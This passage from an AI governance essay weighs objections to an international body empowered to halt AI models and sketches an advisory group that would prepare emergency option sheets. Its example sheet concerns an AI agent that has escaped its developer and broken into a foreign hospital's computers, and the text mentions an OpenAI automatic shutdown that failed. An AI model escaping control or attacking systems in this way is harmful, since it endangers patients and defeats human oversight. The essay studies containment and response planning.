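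China might also refuse. Wilkinson and colleagues think China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. A government that publicly favours coordination may still reject the checks that would make a halt enforceable.

Officials could also misuse a power to stop models. On 27 August a federal court ruled that the US Defense Department had acted unlawfully when it labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". According to Faegre Drinker (2026), the court found that the label was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's refusal to drop limits on the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. An international body would be open to similar abuse, since a state could call a rival's best model dangerous to slow that rival down. Anthropic could challenge the label in an American court, but a company facing an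 international order might have no court to appeal to.

Some people distrust a slowdown because of who is asking for it. Luo accepts that the incidents at OpenAI were real, but notes that the companies calling for everyone to slow down are the ones in the lead. A limit on further progress could protect that lead. She answers that the same rules should apply to everyone. That is fair, but a rule that froze every company at its present level would still favor the leaders.

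These arguments are strong against an international body that could order a halt, but weaker against clear national powers, because governments will act in an emergency whether or not they have suitable laws. In June, for example, the US government used an export letter. Even Anthropic, which had just lost two models because of that letter, wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts.

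### An AI advisory group without command

States could create a group that prepares responses but cannot order them, as SMPAG does for asteroids. Neither Trump's objection nor the danger of abuse rules this out. This sketch is an inference from SMPAG's strengths and weaknesses, and no government has proposed it in this form.

The members could be national AI institutes and cybersecurity agencies, including Chinese ones. Countries without frontier developers would need seats too, since harm may occur there. Companies could give technical advice but would have no vote. The group's main product would be a set of short option sheets, each covering one type of emergency. For example, the sheet for an AI agent that has escaped from its developer and broken into a foreign hospital's computers might look like this, with times given only as rough illustrations.

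| Option | Who could do it | Time needed | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the model's output | The developer | Seconds to hours | Copies elsewhere keep running |
| Block the agent's connections | The hospital or its internet provider | Minutes to hours | The agent finds another route |
| Disconnect the affected computers | The hospital | Minutes | Patients' treatment is delayed |
| Withdraw the model from all users | The developer, or its government | Hours to days | Defenders lose it too |
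| Repair the flaw the agent used | The software's maker and its users | Days to months | Attackers learn about the flaw |

Each sheet would also name the official in each country who could make the decision, the legal authority for it and the latest time at which it would still help. Participants in NASA's 2024 asteroid exercise lacked this information. The group would have to revise the sheets every few months, because methods of attack and defences change much faster than spacecraft do.

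In an emergency, the group's staff could send the relevant sheet without waiting for consensus. Members who disagreed with it could attach their objections. The officials handling the emergency would still make the decision, but they would not have to come up with the options themselves.

Exercises would probably help the most. They should include the people who would be on duty, and developers should practise stopping a real but harmless training run. Such a test might have revealed before September that OpenAI's automatic shutdown didn't work. An exercise in withdrawing a model might have led officials to plan an exemption for defenders before June. Neither exercise would have taken much effort.

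The group could not make a government act, and it would have no influence over a company that kept an incident secret. If a model's weights were public, the group could do little except help organize repairs. The United States might refuse to join anything that resembled global governance, and without American and Chinese members the group would have to plan for models it knew little about. Some option sheets would be sensitive, because an attacker could learn from a detailed plan for protecting a hospital which defences to expect.

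Deciding by consensus could also lead the group to avoid the hardest subjects, as SMPAG did with nuclear devices. For an AI group, one such subject would be how to respond to a country that refused to stop a dangerous training run. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow its members to disrupt such a project, but a voluntary group that included that country would be very unlikely to plan for this.
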